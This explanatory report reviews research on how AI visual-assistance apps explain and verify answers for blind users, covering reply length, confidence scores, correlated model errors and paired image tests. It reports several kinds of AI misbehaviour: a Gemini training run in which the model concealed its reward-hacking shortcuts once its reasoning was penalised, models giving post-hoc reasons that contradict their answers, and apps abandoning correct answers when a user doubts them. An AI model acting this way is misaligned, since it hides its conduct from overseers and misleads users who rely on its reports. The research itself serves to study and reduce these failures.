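The Maryland participants practised with the app in a laboratory and then used it for 10 days in daily life. In the daily-life conversations, they typed or spoke a median of 10 words and received 160 in return. In the laboratory, the medians were 20 and 242. At 200 words a minute, a 160-word reply takes 48 seconds to hear. Many blind people set their screen readers much faster than that, but they still can't glance down a page for the one sentence they need. A system that justified every statement would give them even more to listen to.

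Much of the length came from the app's design. Be My AI described the whole photo before the user could ask anything, and six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation. One participant looking for her TV remote wanted the app to tell her only that the remote wasn't in the picture, so she could quickly take another photo.

Even a short reason based on the photo may not be what the user needs. Robinson (2026), in an article for the University of Maryland, describes a participant who asked an app whether his sausages were brown yet. It replied that some spots were still slightly pink. That was a good explanation of why they weren't ready, but he had to take about four photos before they were done. He would have preferred advice, such as stirring them and waiting another five minutes.

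A conversation lets users ask for reasons only when they want them. Sakib and colleagues interviewed six blind and low-vision screen-reader users who had experience with generative AI. The researchers discussed two situations, identifying an object and getting help with a decision, and compared explanations based on descriptive details, rules, comparisons and dialogue. Participants strongly preferred dialogue. One wanted a short description first, with an option to hear more.

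This preference also fits how participants' trust depended on the stakes. One participant would double-check anything about medicine but didn't care whether a can contained Coke or Pepsi. Explaining how the system recognized the can would waste that person's time.

If a system explains its answers only on request, users have to know which answers to question. For medicines and other high-stakes questions, it should therefore give the most important evidence without being asked. Usually this would be the exact words on the label and a note about any part it couldn't read, which adds only a few seconds.

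Some Maryland participants looked for evidence by breaking a question into parts. One, who was baking, asked separately about her dough's size, surface, air bubbles and flour instead of asking only whether it was ready. She said this was the only way to be sure the answer was completely correct. The separate answers do give her more to compare with what she can feel. But a model that classifies the dough as ready may also describe the bubbles that ready dough usually has, even if the photo doesn't show them, so four consistent answers from one model about one photo are weaker evidence than they seem.

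### When users blame themselves

Participants in the interviews by Sakib and colleagues often blamed their own photography when an app failed. "Garbage in, garbage out," one said, explaining that the app couldn't identify an object if the lighting or distance was wrong. Poor photos are often the cause, but models also misread photos that sighted people can read, and a user who always blames the photo will never discover this.

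A report on photo quality can correct or reinforce this impression. If the app says the photo is blurry when the real problem is an unusual typeface, the user may take five more photos of a label that the model can't read. Sakib and colleagues recommend that explanations distinguish poor photos from mistakes by the model. This is good advice but hard to follow, because when a model misreads a clear photo, there may be no sign that anything went wrong. An app could at least avoid blaming the photo unless a separate check has found a fault in it.

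Six interviews can't establish how common self-blame is. Most of the participants came through one organization, the National Federation of the Blind, and five of the six were women. Some also distrusted the apps. One said the systems sometimes made things up just to give an answer, which made her hesitant to rely on them.

### Wording and confidence scores

Blind people may blame themselves for a system's mistakes, but they may also explain the mistakes away. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind or visually impaired people use automatic captions in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. The participants trusted the captions a great deal, and when one clashed with the rest of a post, they filled in details to reconcile the two. For example, someone who finds the caption "a man on a surfboard" under a post about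 a wedding might conclude that the couple married at the beach.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested the effect of wording in an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people. People were more likely to attribute a mismatch to a bad caption when the caption emphasized the chance that it was wrong, and more likely to assume that some detail was missing when it emphasized the chance that it was right. Listeners may therefore treat "70% likely to be right" and "30% likely to be wrong" differently, even though the two are logically equivalent.

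More doubt was helpful here because the captions didn't fit their posts. But the same wording could also make people doubt correct captions, and users may stop listening to the warning if an app attaches it to every answer. It is best reserved for answers where an error is fairly likely or would do serious harm.

A newer study, *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), tested ways of scoring the explanations themselves. It starts with a photo of a building with a clock. Asked what time of day it was, a model answered "noon" and mentioned the clock and the shadows, but the right answer was "afternoon". The explanation sounded sensible, but the shadows did not show that the sun was at its highest, and the model never reported the time on the clock.

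The researchers' first score, visual fidelity, measures whether the details in an explanation are in the photo. One model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, and a second model answers them from the photo. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The noon explanation scored 0.50.

Their other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. The method removes the possible answers from the text of the explanation, then estimates how strongly the rest supports each one. For a chosen answer $a_0$ and an explanation $E$:

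$$C = \frac{P(E \text{ supports } a_0)}{\sum_{a} P(E \text{ supports } a)}$$

The noon explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Its contrastiveness was therefore 0.98/1.71, or about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which suggests that the explanation is weak even though it sounds confident.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants judged whether a model's answer to a question about a photo was right. They saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the photo. On one set of general questions, also showing the combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The trends were similar for VizWiz questions. These figures exclude anyone who answered "unsure", and the participants were online workers,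 not blind people with experience of apps that answer visual questions.

People responded in much the same way when the researchers relabelled the score as general "AI confidence". This doesn't contradict the finding of MacLeod and colleagues, because they changed whether a caption emphasized success or failure. The scores' calibration mattered most, accounting for about 60% of the variation in how well people judged the answers.

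An app can also present scores as descriptions. For example, it could say that a second model confirmed the clock but not the position of the sun. These descriptions helped people more than numbers did for visual fidelity scores, but less for contrastiveness scores. The user also learns from a description which detail is doubtful and can ask about it.

On VizWiz questions answered by GPT-4o, the combined score was on average slightly lower for right answers than for wrong ones. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to strict marking that counted valid answers as wrong, but the scores have not yet proved reliable on the photos that matter most for an assistive app.

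The second obstacle is that contrastiveness would be of little use in checking the banana's colour. Removing the possible answers from "the skin in the centre is yellow" leaves "the skin in the centre is", which supports every colour equally. Visual fidelity could still help, but the model that checks the skin may have the same colour prior as the model that answered, in which case it would confirm the mistake.

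### Whether models follow their own reasons

*When to Call an Apple Red* tests whether a model's stated rule matches what it does. The researchers took black-and-white outline drawings of 220 objects and coloured between 0% and 100% of each one in small patches. Some objects got their usual colour (a red apple) and others an unusual one (a blue strawberry). For comparison, the set also included plain shapes, such as pentagons, which have no usual colour.

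Five models named the colour of each object in the image. They also gave a threshold for how much of an object must be a colour before the object counts as that colour. A model with a 50% threshold should call an apple that is 40% red "white" and one that is 60% red "red". The researchers counted an answer as faithful if it followed the model's own threshold. Any reasonable threshold was acceptable, so a model couldn't fail merely because its threshold differed from someone else's.

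GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named an object's usual colour for 15% to 25% of completely uncoloured objects. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 human participants never did, and no model named a colour for an uncoloured shape. When only 20% of an object was covered in its usual colour, all five models named that colour more than half the time, while people answered "white" about 70% of the time.

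The models also broke their own rules. The paper reports that GPT-5-mini did so in nearly 60% of cases on objects in their usual colours. This figure probably covers only the partly coloured drawings on which it did worst. Five of the 13 coverage levels were above 55%, where models almost always named the colour, as a rule of about 50% requires. An average of 60% over all levels would therefore mean that GPT-5-mini broke its rule on almost every drawing at the other eight levels, including the uncoloured ones, but it called most of those white, as the rule requires.

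The next table gives a broader measure, the average gap in percentage points between how often a model named the colour and how often its own rule required it to.

| Model | Objects in usual colour | Objects in unusual colour | Plain shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
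| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

Every model followed its rule best on shapes and worst on objects in their usual colours. The drawings of objects contained more lines than the shapes did, but even after the researchers adjusted for this, models were 5 to 32 points less faithful on objects in their usual colours than on shapes. People were about two points more faithful on those objects than on shapes, a difference that could have been due to chance.

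People also broke their stated rules, so it might seem unfair to call the models unfaithful. People who stated a rule before seeing the drawings required 60% coverage on average, but began to name the colour at about 33%. Those who stated it afterwards required 52% and began at about 26%. People scored very badly against their stated rules on drawings that were about half coloured.

The researchers attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of an area is coloured. Someone who thinks a drawing is 60% red when it is really 33% red can follow a 60% rule sincerely and still appear to break it. When the researchers used each group's actual switching point instead, people were consistent more than 80% of the time.

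The same explanation may partly apply to GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, which also overestimated coverage, but not to GPT-5-mini, whose estimates were close to the true values. In one example, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50%, noted that an apple was predominantly white and then answered "red".

When the input included a drawing, the thresholds in the models' stated rules rose with the amount of colour in the drawing. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold for familiar objects rose from about 30% for uncoloured drawings to over 60% for fully coloured ones. This effect disappeared when models stated the rule before being given any drawing.

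Claude Opus 4.6, the most faithful of the five, still gave four different accounts of an apple that was 10% red.

| When it stated its rule | Red needed to call the apple red | Its estimate of the red area | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same reply as the answer | 30% | Not reported | Red |
| After seeing the apple but before answering | 30% | 15–25% | Red |
| After answering | 75% | 10–15% | White |
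| Before seeing the apple | 65% | 30–40% | White |

The model claimed that the 75% rule matched an industry standard for colour detection, which would probably make it sound more authoritative to a listener than the other three. But the model stated the rule after it had already answered "white", so the rule could not have produced the answer.

These results are only indirect evidence about explanations in assistive apps. A general rule about coverage differs from a reason for one answer, and few blind users photograph half-coloured drawings. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. But colour is an easy subject, and poor perception can't explain GPT-5-mini's errors. If a model's stated reason doesn't control its answer on this easy subject, it would be rash to assume that it does for a blurred medicine label.

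Other research that the paper reviews supports the same conclusion. It distinguishes explanations that justify an answer the model has already produced from chains of reasoning that look coherent but don't affect the answer. One of the studies found that when something in an image biases a model, the bias rarely appears in the model's reasoning, although biases that come from text appear more often.

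### Training a model to give better reasons

Developers might try to solve this problem by rewarding good explanations and penalizing bad ones, but Google found a serious risk in doing so. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting credit for a task without properly doing it) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

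According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty itself made the model mention them less often.

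The run was small and didn't test explanations of photos, and Google did not use it for any released model. But a developer of an assistive app could easily make a similar mistake. If human raters dislike "yellow, because bananas are usually yellow", training could teach a model to mention the banana's skin instead while still relying on its prior. The explanations would sound better without the answers becoming more accurate, and users would lose the warning that the answer didn't come from the photo.

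Feedback from blind users could have the same effect, since they can't see whether an explanation is true. In the Maryland laboratory sessions, one participant rated a reply as helpful even though she couldn't find the door using only the app's replies. The researchers think participants may have wanted to be positive about the technology.

Google responds by avoiding training models against the systems that monitor their reasoning, according to a passage from the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. For an assistive system, a safer approach would be to reward answers that change correctly when the photo changes, without rewarding or penalizing how the reasons are worded.

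### When a convincing explanation is worse than none

An explanation should raise a listener's trust only if right answers get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. If the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, then after a convincing explanation:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

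For the app in the 2024 diary study, the odds that an answer was right were about 2.8 to 1, or a 74% chance. If the app had added a fluent explanation to every answer, right or wrong, the fraction would have been 1 and the chance would have stayed at 74%.

A listener might instead assume that wrong answers get convincing explanations only a quarter as often as right ones, because people often find it harder to justify a false statement than a true one. They would then multiply the odds that an answer is right by four, to about 11 to 1, and believe it had a 92% chance of being right. They might act on it even when a mistake would do 10 times as much harm as a right answer would do good, although the real odds justify acting only up to 2.8 times.

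The factor of four is invented, but any increase in trust is a mistake if the explanation carries no information. He and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations convinced people that wrong answers were right. Their own experiment always included an explanation, so it measured the benefit of adding scores but not the harm done by the explanations.

Blind listeners may be especially vulnerable to this. The captions in the study by MacLeod and colleagues gave no reasons, yet participants supplied their own details to make sense of them. An explanation would supply such details for them. It may also discourage people from checking, since someone told that a label "clearly reads 200 milligrams below the brand name" may feel no need for a second opinion.

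A listener who gets an answer without an explanation is at least aware that they don't know what it is based on. An app that can't give reliable reasons would therefore do better to give just the answer, with a calibrated warning that it may be wrong.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

Dialogue seems to let users test an explanation. A participant interviewed by Sakib and colleagues liked being able to ask, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" In this example, the app apologized and said that, on a closer look, the shirt was maroon. The researchers see such exchanges as a way for users to contest an answer and make the system check it.

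When a model "looks closer" after a user doubts its answer, a typical app sends it the same photo again, along with the conversation so far. Unless the app enlarges part of the photo or takes a new one, the model has no new visual evidence. The only new information is the user's doubt, and a model can change its answer for that reason alone.

In a similar exchange in the Maryland study, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed in a supermarket as $699.90. A participant asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the app corrected itself. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues note that this kind of challenge led to correct information, but that nobody could tell whether the system had used the image again or merely agreed. The participant had supplied the right price in his question, and the app might also have agreed if he had suggested a wrong one.

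A user's suggestion can strongly influence a model. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which plausible but wrong advice from users lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 67.4% to 36.0%. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss. The tasks involved working on a computer, so the size of the effect may differ for photos.

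Challenges can therefore lower accuracy even when they correct most mistakes. Suppose a model corrects 80% of its wrong answers when the user challenges them, but also abandons 30% of its right ones. If 74% of its answers are initially right, challenging all of them leaves about 73% right. Challenges would help only users who already have some reason to suspect an answer.

Users can reduce this risk by not suggesting an answer. Asking the app to read the price one digit at a time is better than asking "Does it say $69.99?" They can also challenge an answer they know is right, such as the colour of a familiar shirt. If the app changes that answer too, its other corrections are weak evidence that its first answers were wrong.

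When a user challenges an answer, an app could enlarge the relevant part of the photo and send it to the model without the earlier answer or the user's doubt. It could then report whether the second reading agreed with the first. The second reading would still come from the same model with the same priors, but the claim to have looked again would be true.

### Reasons that users can check

Explanations can still be useful despite the doubts about their faithfulness. If an app says that a carton has a round plastic cap on top, the user can feel for the cap. This gives the user evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the model, whether or not the cap influenced the model's answer.

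The most useful reasons therefore mention things that a blind person can test by touch, with a barcode, from context or with another photo.

| Question | Reason that is hard to check | Reason that gives the user something to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which bottle is the sanitizer? | "The label looks like a sanitizer label." | "It is the bottle with the pump, to the left of your hand." |
| What is in this can? | "The picture shows beans." | "The label reads 'kidney beans', and there is a barcode near the seam." |
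| Is this salad still good? | "The leaves look fresh." | "The date on the bag is 12 March." |
| Is this the way out? | "It looks like an exit." | "There is a push bar across the door at waist height." |

Confirming one detail of an answer doesn't prove the rest. If an app describes a shirt as red with a pocket on the left, the user can feel for the pocket. Finding it confirms that the app has described the right shirt, but it is little evidence about the colour, because a system could describe every seam and button correctly and still call a green shirt red.

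How strongly a check supports an answer depends on whether the checked detail would also have been wrong if the answer were wrong. If an app identifies a can as beans by reading the label, a barcode scan that also gives "beans" strongly supports that answer, because a barcode reader and a vision-language model rarely make the same mistake. If the app reads a medicine box as "16 tablets, 200 mg", the user can count the tablets. Finding 16 shows that the app probably read the right part of the box, but it could still have misread the strength, which needs to be checked separately.

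Users can't check some answers this way. A person who wants to know whether two shades of blue match can't tell by touch, and a second photo in the same light may repeat the error. An honest system can only describe the conditions, for example that the lamp gives everything an orange tint, and suggest trying daylight or asking another person.

The system also needs to give its reasons early enough for the user to act on them. Sakib and colleagues warn that AI systems increasingly carry out series of actions, such as filling in a form or making a purchase, and that an early mistake can affect every later step. Taking another photo won't undo a message the system has already sent. The researchers recommend that such systems explain each step and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. Before reordering a medicine, for example, a system could read out the name and strength from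 the label and ask whether they match the prescription.

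## How users check an answer without sight

A blind person whose app has just read "200 mg" from a box of tablets can feel the tablets, photograph the box again, try another app, scan the barcode or ask somebody. Each check catches only some mistakes.

| Check | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, sound or smell | The wrong kind of object, such as crackers for soup | Wrong colours, wrong print, and wrong flavours in identical packaging |
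| Context and prior knowledge | Answers that make no sense | Plausible answers, such as a dose that is off by one digit |
| Another photo from a new angle | Errors caused by glare, blur or missing text | Errors caused by the model's prior |
| A second app | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |
| A barcode | The wrong product | Anything outside the product record, usually including the expiry date |
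| A sighted person | Most misreadings | The person's own slips |

Scanning a barcode is probably the strongest check that a user can do alone, because the scanner looks up a number instead of interpreting a picture. Different strengths of a medicine normally have different product codes, so a scan may distinguish 200 mg from 400 mg if the user has the original box and the app's database lists the product. But one participant in *Misfitting With AI* described spending about six minutes looking for the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery, and then Seeing AI didn't recognize it.

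### Which mistakes people notice

*Misfitting With AI* draws on interviews with 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, in September and October 2023. All 26 used Seeing AI, but only seven had used Be My AI, which was still in testing, so most of their experience was with older software.

Participants easily noticed answers that made no sense. They knew that a web address ending in "dot corn" really ended in "dot com", and that "Heetos" were Cheetos. Seeing AI read straight across the columns on a brownie box and mixed the recipe with the nutrition information, which was frustrating but obviously wrong.

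Plausible errors were harder to notice. The app read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st, when the correct date was January 10th. It also read out the questions on forms without mentioning the checkboxes or the blank spaces for answers.

Omissions are a problem for every method in the table, because users can check only what they hear or think to ask about. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, 10 blind and low-vision people asked a sighted researcher acting as an AI about 3D computer models. Participants formed a general impression of each model but often couldn't specify a change to it, because that required details they hadn't known to ask about.

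Touch and sound worked best for familiar things. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* shook cans to tell beans from tomatoes. One rejected the label "possibly ice pop" after feeling corn on the cob through its wrapper. Another was fairly sure from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one, although Seeing AI called it light blue. The participant could check this only because they already knew which shirt was lavender.

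After Be My AI read out the extension number of a participant's office phone, the participant dialled it and reached the school counsellor instead. The same person doubted the app's claim that there was a vending machine in the staff room, but a colleague confirmed it. Checking can therefore stop users from rejecting correct answers as well as help them catch wrong ones.

Many participants first tried an app on things they already knew. One used Be My AI in a bar they visited often, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Such tests can expose weaknesses, but a correct answer about an ordinary object may reflect what is typical in the model's training data rather than what is in the photo. A familiar object in an unusual colour would be a better test, because the typical answer would be wrong.

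*More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 blind and low-vision users of generative AI. They found answers easiest to check when they already knew the subject. One user caught a wrong measurement this way, although the app had given no warning.

### Contesting an answer, and what users want

Participants in *Misfitting With AI* who challenged Be My AI had mixed results. It apologized for giving one user the wrong extension number, and the user hoped such feedback would improve it. But it kept calling another participant's white cane a hiking pole, even after the participant asked whether it was a white cane. Seeing AI did not let users ask about its answers.

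Participants wanted better directions for aiming the camera, such as being told to rotate a bottle, and a way to contest answers. One wanted to save replies to compare later. They disagreed about confidence scores. One thought a score would show when to ask a person to read a document instead, and another wanted the app to mark the uncertain passage. A third doubted that an app could measure its own accuracy without the original document to compare against.

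They also disagreed about giving feedback. One participant used Seeing AI so often that a feedback request after every scan "would drive me crazy". Another said feedback was work and companies should pay for it.

### A test with similar products

Hong and Kacorri measured how well people find errors. They first interviewed 12 blind and low-vision people, aged 32 to 70, about the apps they used. The interviews covered 20 pairings of a person with an app. In 16 of these, the person cared about recognition errors, but in nine they never checked the results.

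The participants then tested an app at home on 15 groceries that the researchers had delivered. They photographed each product and judged whether the app had named it correctly, then repeated the task with all 15. When the app had low confidence, it replied "Don't know" and the participant took more photos until it gave a name. The app was right 76% of the time.

On average, participants found 49% of the errors. They found 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could have been due to chance. Their time per decision fell from 6.8 seconds to 4.2. Practicing without being told the right answers apparently made them faster but no more accurate.

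Of the names they accepted, participants were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct ones and 84% of the wrong ones, so their certainty did little to help them spot errors. Even so, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

Checking still reduced errors. About 14% of the names participants accepted were wrong, compared with 24% of all the names the app gave. On average, each participant rejected fewer than one correct name out of about 23.

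Participants could check an answer more easily when products differed clearly in weight, texture or shape, or when they had a similar product to compare. For example, a participant could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth felt more liquid. Coke and Diet Coke were much harder to tell apart because the cans feel the same. When the app called two cans of sparkling water apricot, a participant realized that one of them had to be the mango.

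The participants knew which 15 products they had and were looking for errors, so people may well miss more of them in daily life. The app also gave only a short name for each object. A vision-language model's longer description contains more details that users can check, but it can also contain more errors.

### Nine descriptions instead of one

Comparing apps by hand is slow, so Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the comparison. Their system sends a photo and a request three times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into single facts and groups those about the same thing. Users can hear the result in three forms:

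| Form | What the user hears |
|---|---|
| List | All nine descriptions in full |
| Combined description | One text with the alternatives, such as a table top that is marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%) |
| Summary | What the models agree on, where they disagree and what only one of them mentions |

The percentages are shares of the nine descriptions, not probabilities that a detail is true.

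Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried the system on nine difficult images, six of them from VizWiz. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that were false, speculative or merely opinions. Each participant got a single description for three images, the list for three, and the combined description with the summary for three. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the combined description.

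| | Single description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged in total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Correctly flagged as false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions and irrelevant remarks | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined description and summary as with a single description. Their flags were also more often correct (88% compared with 78%, excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks).

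However, nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more false ones. Chen and colleagues counted the claims that participants flagged, not the share of unreliable claims that participants found, so the 4.9-fold increase doesn't mean that people became 4.9 times as good at finding the errors in a given description.

When participants heard several descriptions, inconsistencies between them prompted about 95% of the flags. Participants who heard only one description had to rely on weaker clues. Missing detail prompted 13 of their 24 flags, and tentative wording prompted another five. One participant called a chart description very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although the description was among the least accurate.

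The number of correct claims that participants wrongly flagged as unreliable also rose, from 5 to 13, partly because models select different details. For example, only some descriptions of a crowded map mentioned Romania, so one participant flagged that correct claim as unreliable. It is easy to mistake an omission for a contradiction when listening to nine descriptions.

The lower reliability ratings are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues chose ambiguous images, which warranted more doubt. With easy photos, the same doubt could make people reject good answers, but the study did not test this.

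Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred hearing variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. But 13 found the full list too much to process because they had to remember each description while listening to the next. If each took 48 seconds, as a typical Be My AI reply does, hearing all nine would take more than seven minutes.

Disagreements between models can also show users what to check by hand. When one model described a medicine bottle as square and another as round, a participant said he could settle the question by holding the bottle. He would then have less trust in the model that got it wrong.

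### When agreement is good evidence

Comparing models' answers is now common advice. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026), for example, recommends checking AI descriptions of scientific figures against other models and colleagues' assessments. How much comparing models helps depends on why they make mistakes.

Suppose three apps each say whether a banana is yellow or green, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a shared prior for yellow causes every error, they always fail together, so all three are wrong 20% of the time.

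Real apps probably fall somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the probability that a shared cause makes all three wrong, and $r$ the probability that an app is wrong for its own reasons when there is no shared cause. Then:

$$c + (1-c)\,r = 0.2, \qquad P(\text{all wrong}) = c + (1-c)\,r^3$$

| Share of each app's errors with a shared cause | All three wrong | All three agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
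|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 52% | 1.5% |
| One tenth | 2.6% | 56% | 4.7% |
| Half | 10.1% | 73% | 13.8% |
| All | 20% | 100% | 20% |

When apps share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. If all their errors have the same cause, a user who consults three apps learns no more than from one.

Asking the same model again is the weakest version of this check. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models each question eight times, using images that contradict common sense. For an image of a chair floating in mid-air, about seven in eight answers placed the chair on the floor, and one example described its legs resting on the rug. At that rate, a user who asked three times would hear the same wrong answer all three times in about two-thirds of cases.

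In the test, making eight attempts instead of one raised the chance of at least one right answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. Repetition therefore exposes some errors caused by priors, but the user still has to work out which answer is right.

Taking another photo is a better check than asking again about the same one, because the new photo may contain new evidence. A participant interviewed by Sakib and colleagues took three or four pictures from different angles and believed the app if it said "bottle" three times. This can reveal that glare or bad framing caused an error. It helps less when the error comes from the model's prior, since a model biased toward answering "200 mg" will have that bias from every angle.

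Models from different developers also share many errors. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 vision-language models from eight families. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, where 1 would mean that the two models always succeed and fail together. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to only about 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones.

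On one large set of questions about photos, a weighted vote of all 17 models scored 86.7%, barely above the best single model's 86.3%. In 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the test, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

Research on text questions suggests the same. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between families. Switching to another developer's model therefore helps more than asking the same model again, but the errors are still far from independent.

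When models answer incorrectly, they also tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors. If this also holds for photos, comparing apps could become less informative as the models improve, although the models would make fewer errors overall.

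There is some direct evidence that models share errors about images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) gives six examples, including misread colours, in which three models all gave wrong answers with more than 99% confidence. Blurring the relevant part of the picture barely affected their answers.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested models on images edited to contradict expectations. On counting questions, GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong answer 84.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 73.7% of the time. These rates add up to 158.2%, so both models must have given the expected answer on at least 58.2% of the questions. A user who checked one model against the other on those questions would have heard the same wrong number from both.

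Ordinary photos contain far fewer surprises, and newer models have replaced both of these. But the result shows how agreement can mislead someone who is asking because an object may be unusual. Two apps may also run on the same model. In 2025, Be My AI used GPT-4o, so someone who checked its answer with ChatGPT could have been consulting the same model twice.

Disagreement between apps is still a useful warning. But to confirm an important answer, a user needs a check that fails for different reasons than the apps do, such as scanning a barcode or asking someone who can see the label.

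### Who does the checking

Blind people can need minutes for checks that sighted people finish in seconds. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind users described following an AI's instructions for using a computer one step at a time, listening to the screen reader after each step and going back to make sure nothing had broken. One user who was trying to change a screen-reader setting repeated the steps two or three times, thinking they had missed something, before deciding that the instructions were wrong.

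Sakib and colleagues argue that users who take several photos of everything are doing error correction that the system should do. An app could take several frames itself, look for a barcode automatically and save earlier answers for comparison. Chen and colleagues' system runs several models for users, but users still have to judge the differences between the answers. It also sends each photo to three companies, which is a privacy concern if the photo shows a bank statement.

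To save effort, many users check only the answers that seem important. Dey and colleagues found that people accepted AI for everyday tasks but preferred a human for medical, financial and critical navigation information. This is sensible, but users can't always tell beforehand which answers will matter. For example, a user might leave an answer about a biscuit's ingredients unchecked, then offer the biscuit to a guest with an allergy.

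Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is false, $d$ the share of false answers that the check catches, $L$ the loss from acting on a false answer and $k$ the cost of checking. If the check never rejects a correct answer, it is worthwhile on average when

$$p\,d\,L > k$$

Suppose 20% of answers are false, a check catches half of them, and a wrong cooking time wastes 10 minutes. The check then saves one minute on average (0.2 × 0.5 × 10), so it isn't worthwhile if it takes two. With a medicine, the loss from a false answer, $L$, can be so large that almost any effective check is worthwhile. But a check is a waste of time whatever the stakes if the share of errors it catches, $d$, is near zero, as may be the case when a user feels a tablet to check its strength.

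An app doesn't help if checking its answer would have answered the question by itself. If a user won't take a tablet until a relative has read the label, the user could have just asked the relative. In the 2010 VizWiz trial, the first human reply took a little over two minutes, less time than it would take to hear nine long descriptions.

An app can still save work if it reduces the number of things that need checking. For example, it could sort ten letters so that the user has to ask someone about only the one that seems to be a bill. But it might describe the bill as an advertisement, and the user would then probably throw it away unchecked.

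## How to test whether answers depend on the image

A developer, unlike the user, can test whether an answer depends on the photo by changing the photo to remove the evidence for that answer, then asking the same question again. If the answer stays the same, it wasn't grounded in the photo. Ordinary accuracy tests don't include this step, so a system that ignores photos can score higher than one that uses them.

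### Scoring pairs instead of single photos

A test set might contain 100 photos of familiar objects, 90 of them in their usual colour. System A ignores the photos and always gives the usual colour, so it scores 90%. System B uses the photos and is right 85% of the time for both usual and unusual colours. A developer who compared only accuracy would choose System A.

A paired test matches each photo with another in which the object has a different colour, and counts a pair as correct only if the system gets both photos right. System A gives the same answer to both photos, so it gets at least one wrong in every pair and scores 0%. System B gets 15% of the originals and 15% of their partners wrong. These mistakes affect at most 30% of the pairs, which happens when no pair contains two mistakes, so System B scores at least 70%.

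| System | Accuracy on the original photos | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| A, which ignores the photos | 90% | 0% |
| B, which uses them | 85% | 70–85% |

Pairs work best with open questions, because a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions gets both answers right in a quarter of the pairs. A low score can also result from poor colour perception, so testers should record what the wrong answers were. For a blue strawberry, "red" suggests that the system relied on what colour strawberries usually are, while "purple" suggests that it misjudged the shade.

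Recolouring is one of five common ways to test whether answers depend on the image.

| Test | Procedure | Measure | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Send the question without the photo | Accuracy that remains, and how often the reply mentions the missing photo | Whether the model uses a photo when it has one |
| Swap | Send a different photo | How often the model answers as if it were the right one | Whether the model reads fine detail in the right photo |
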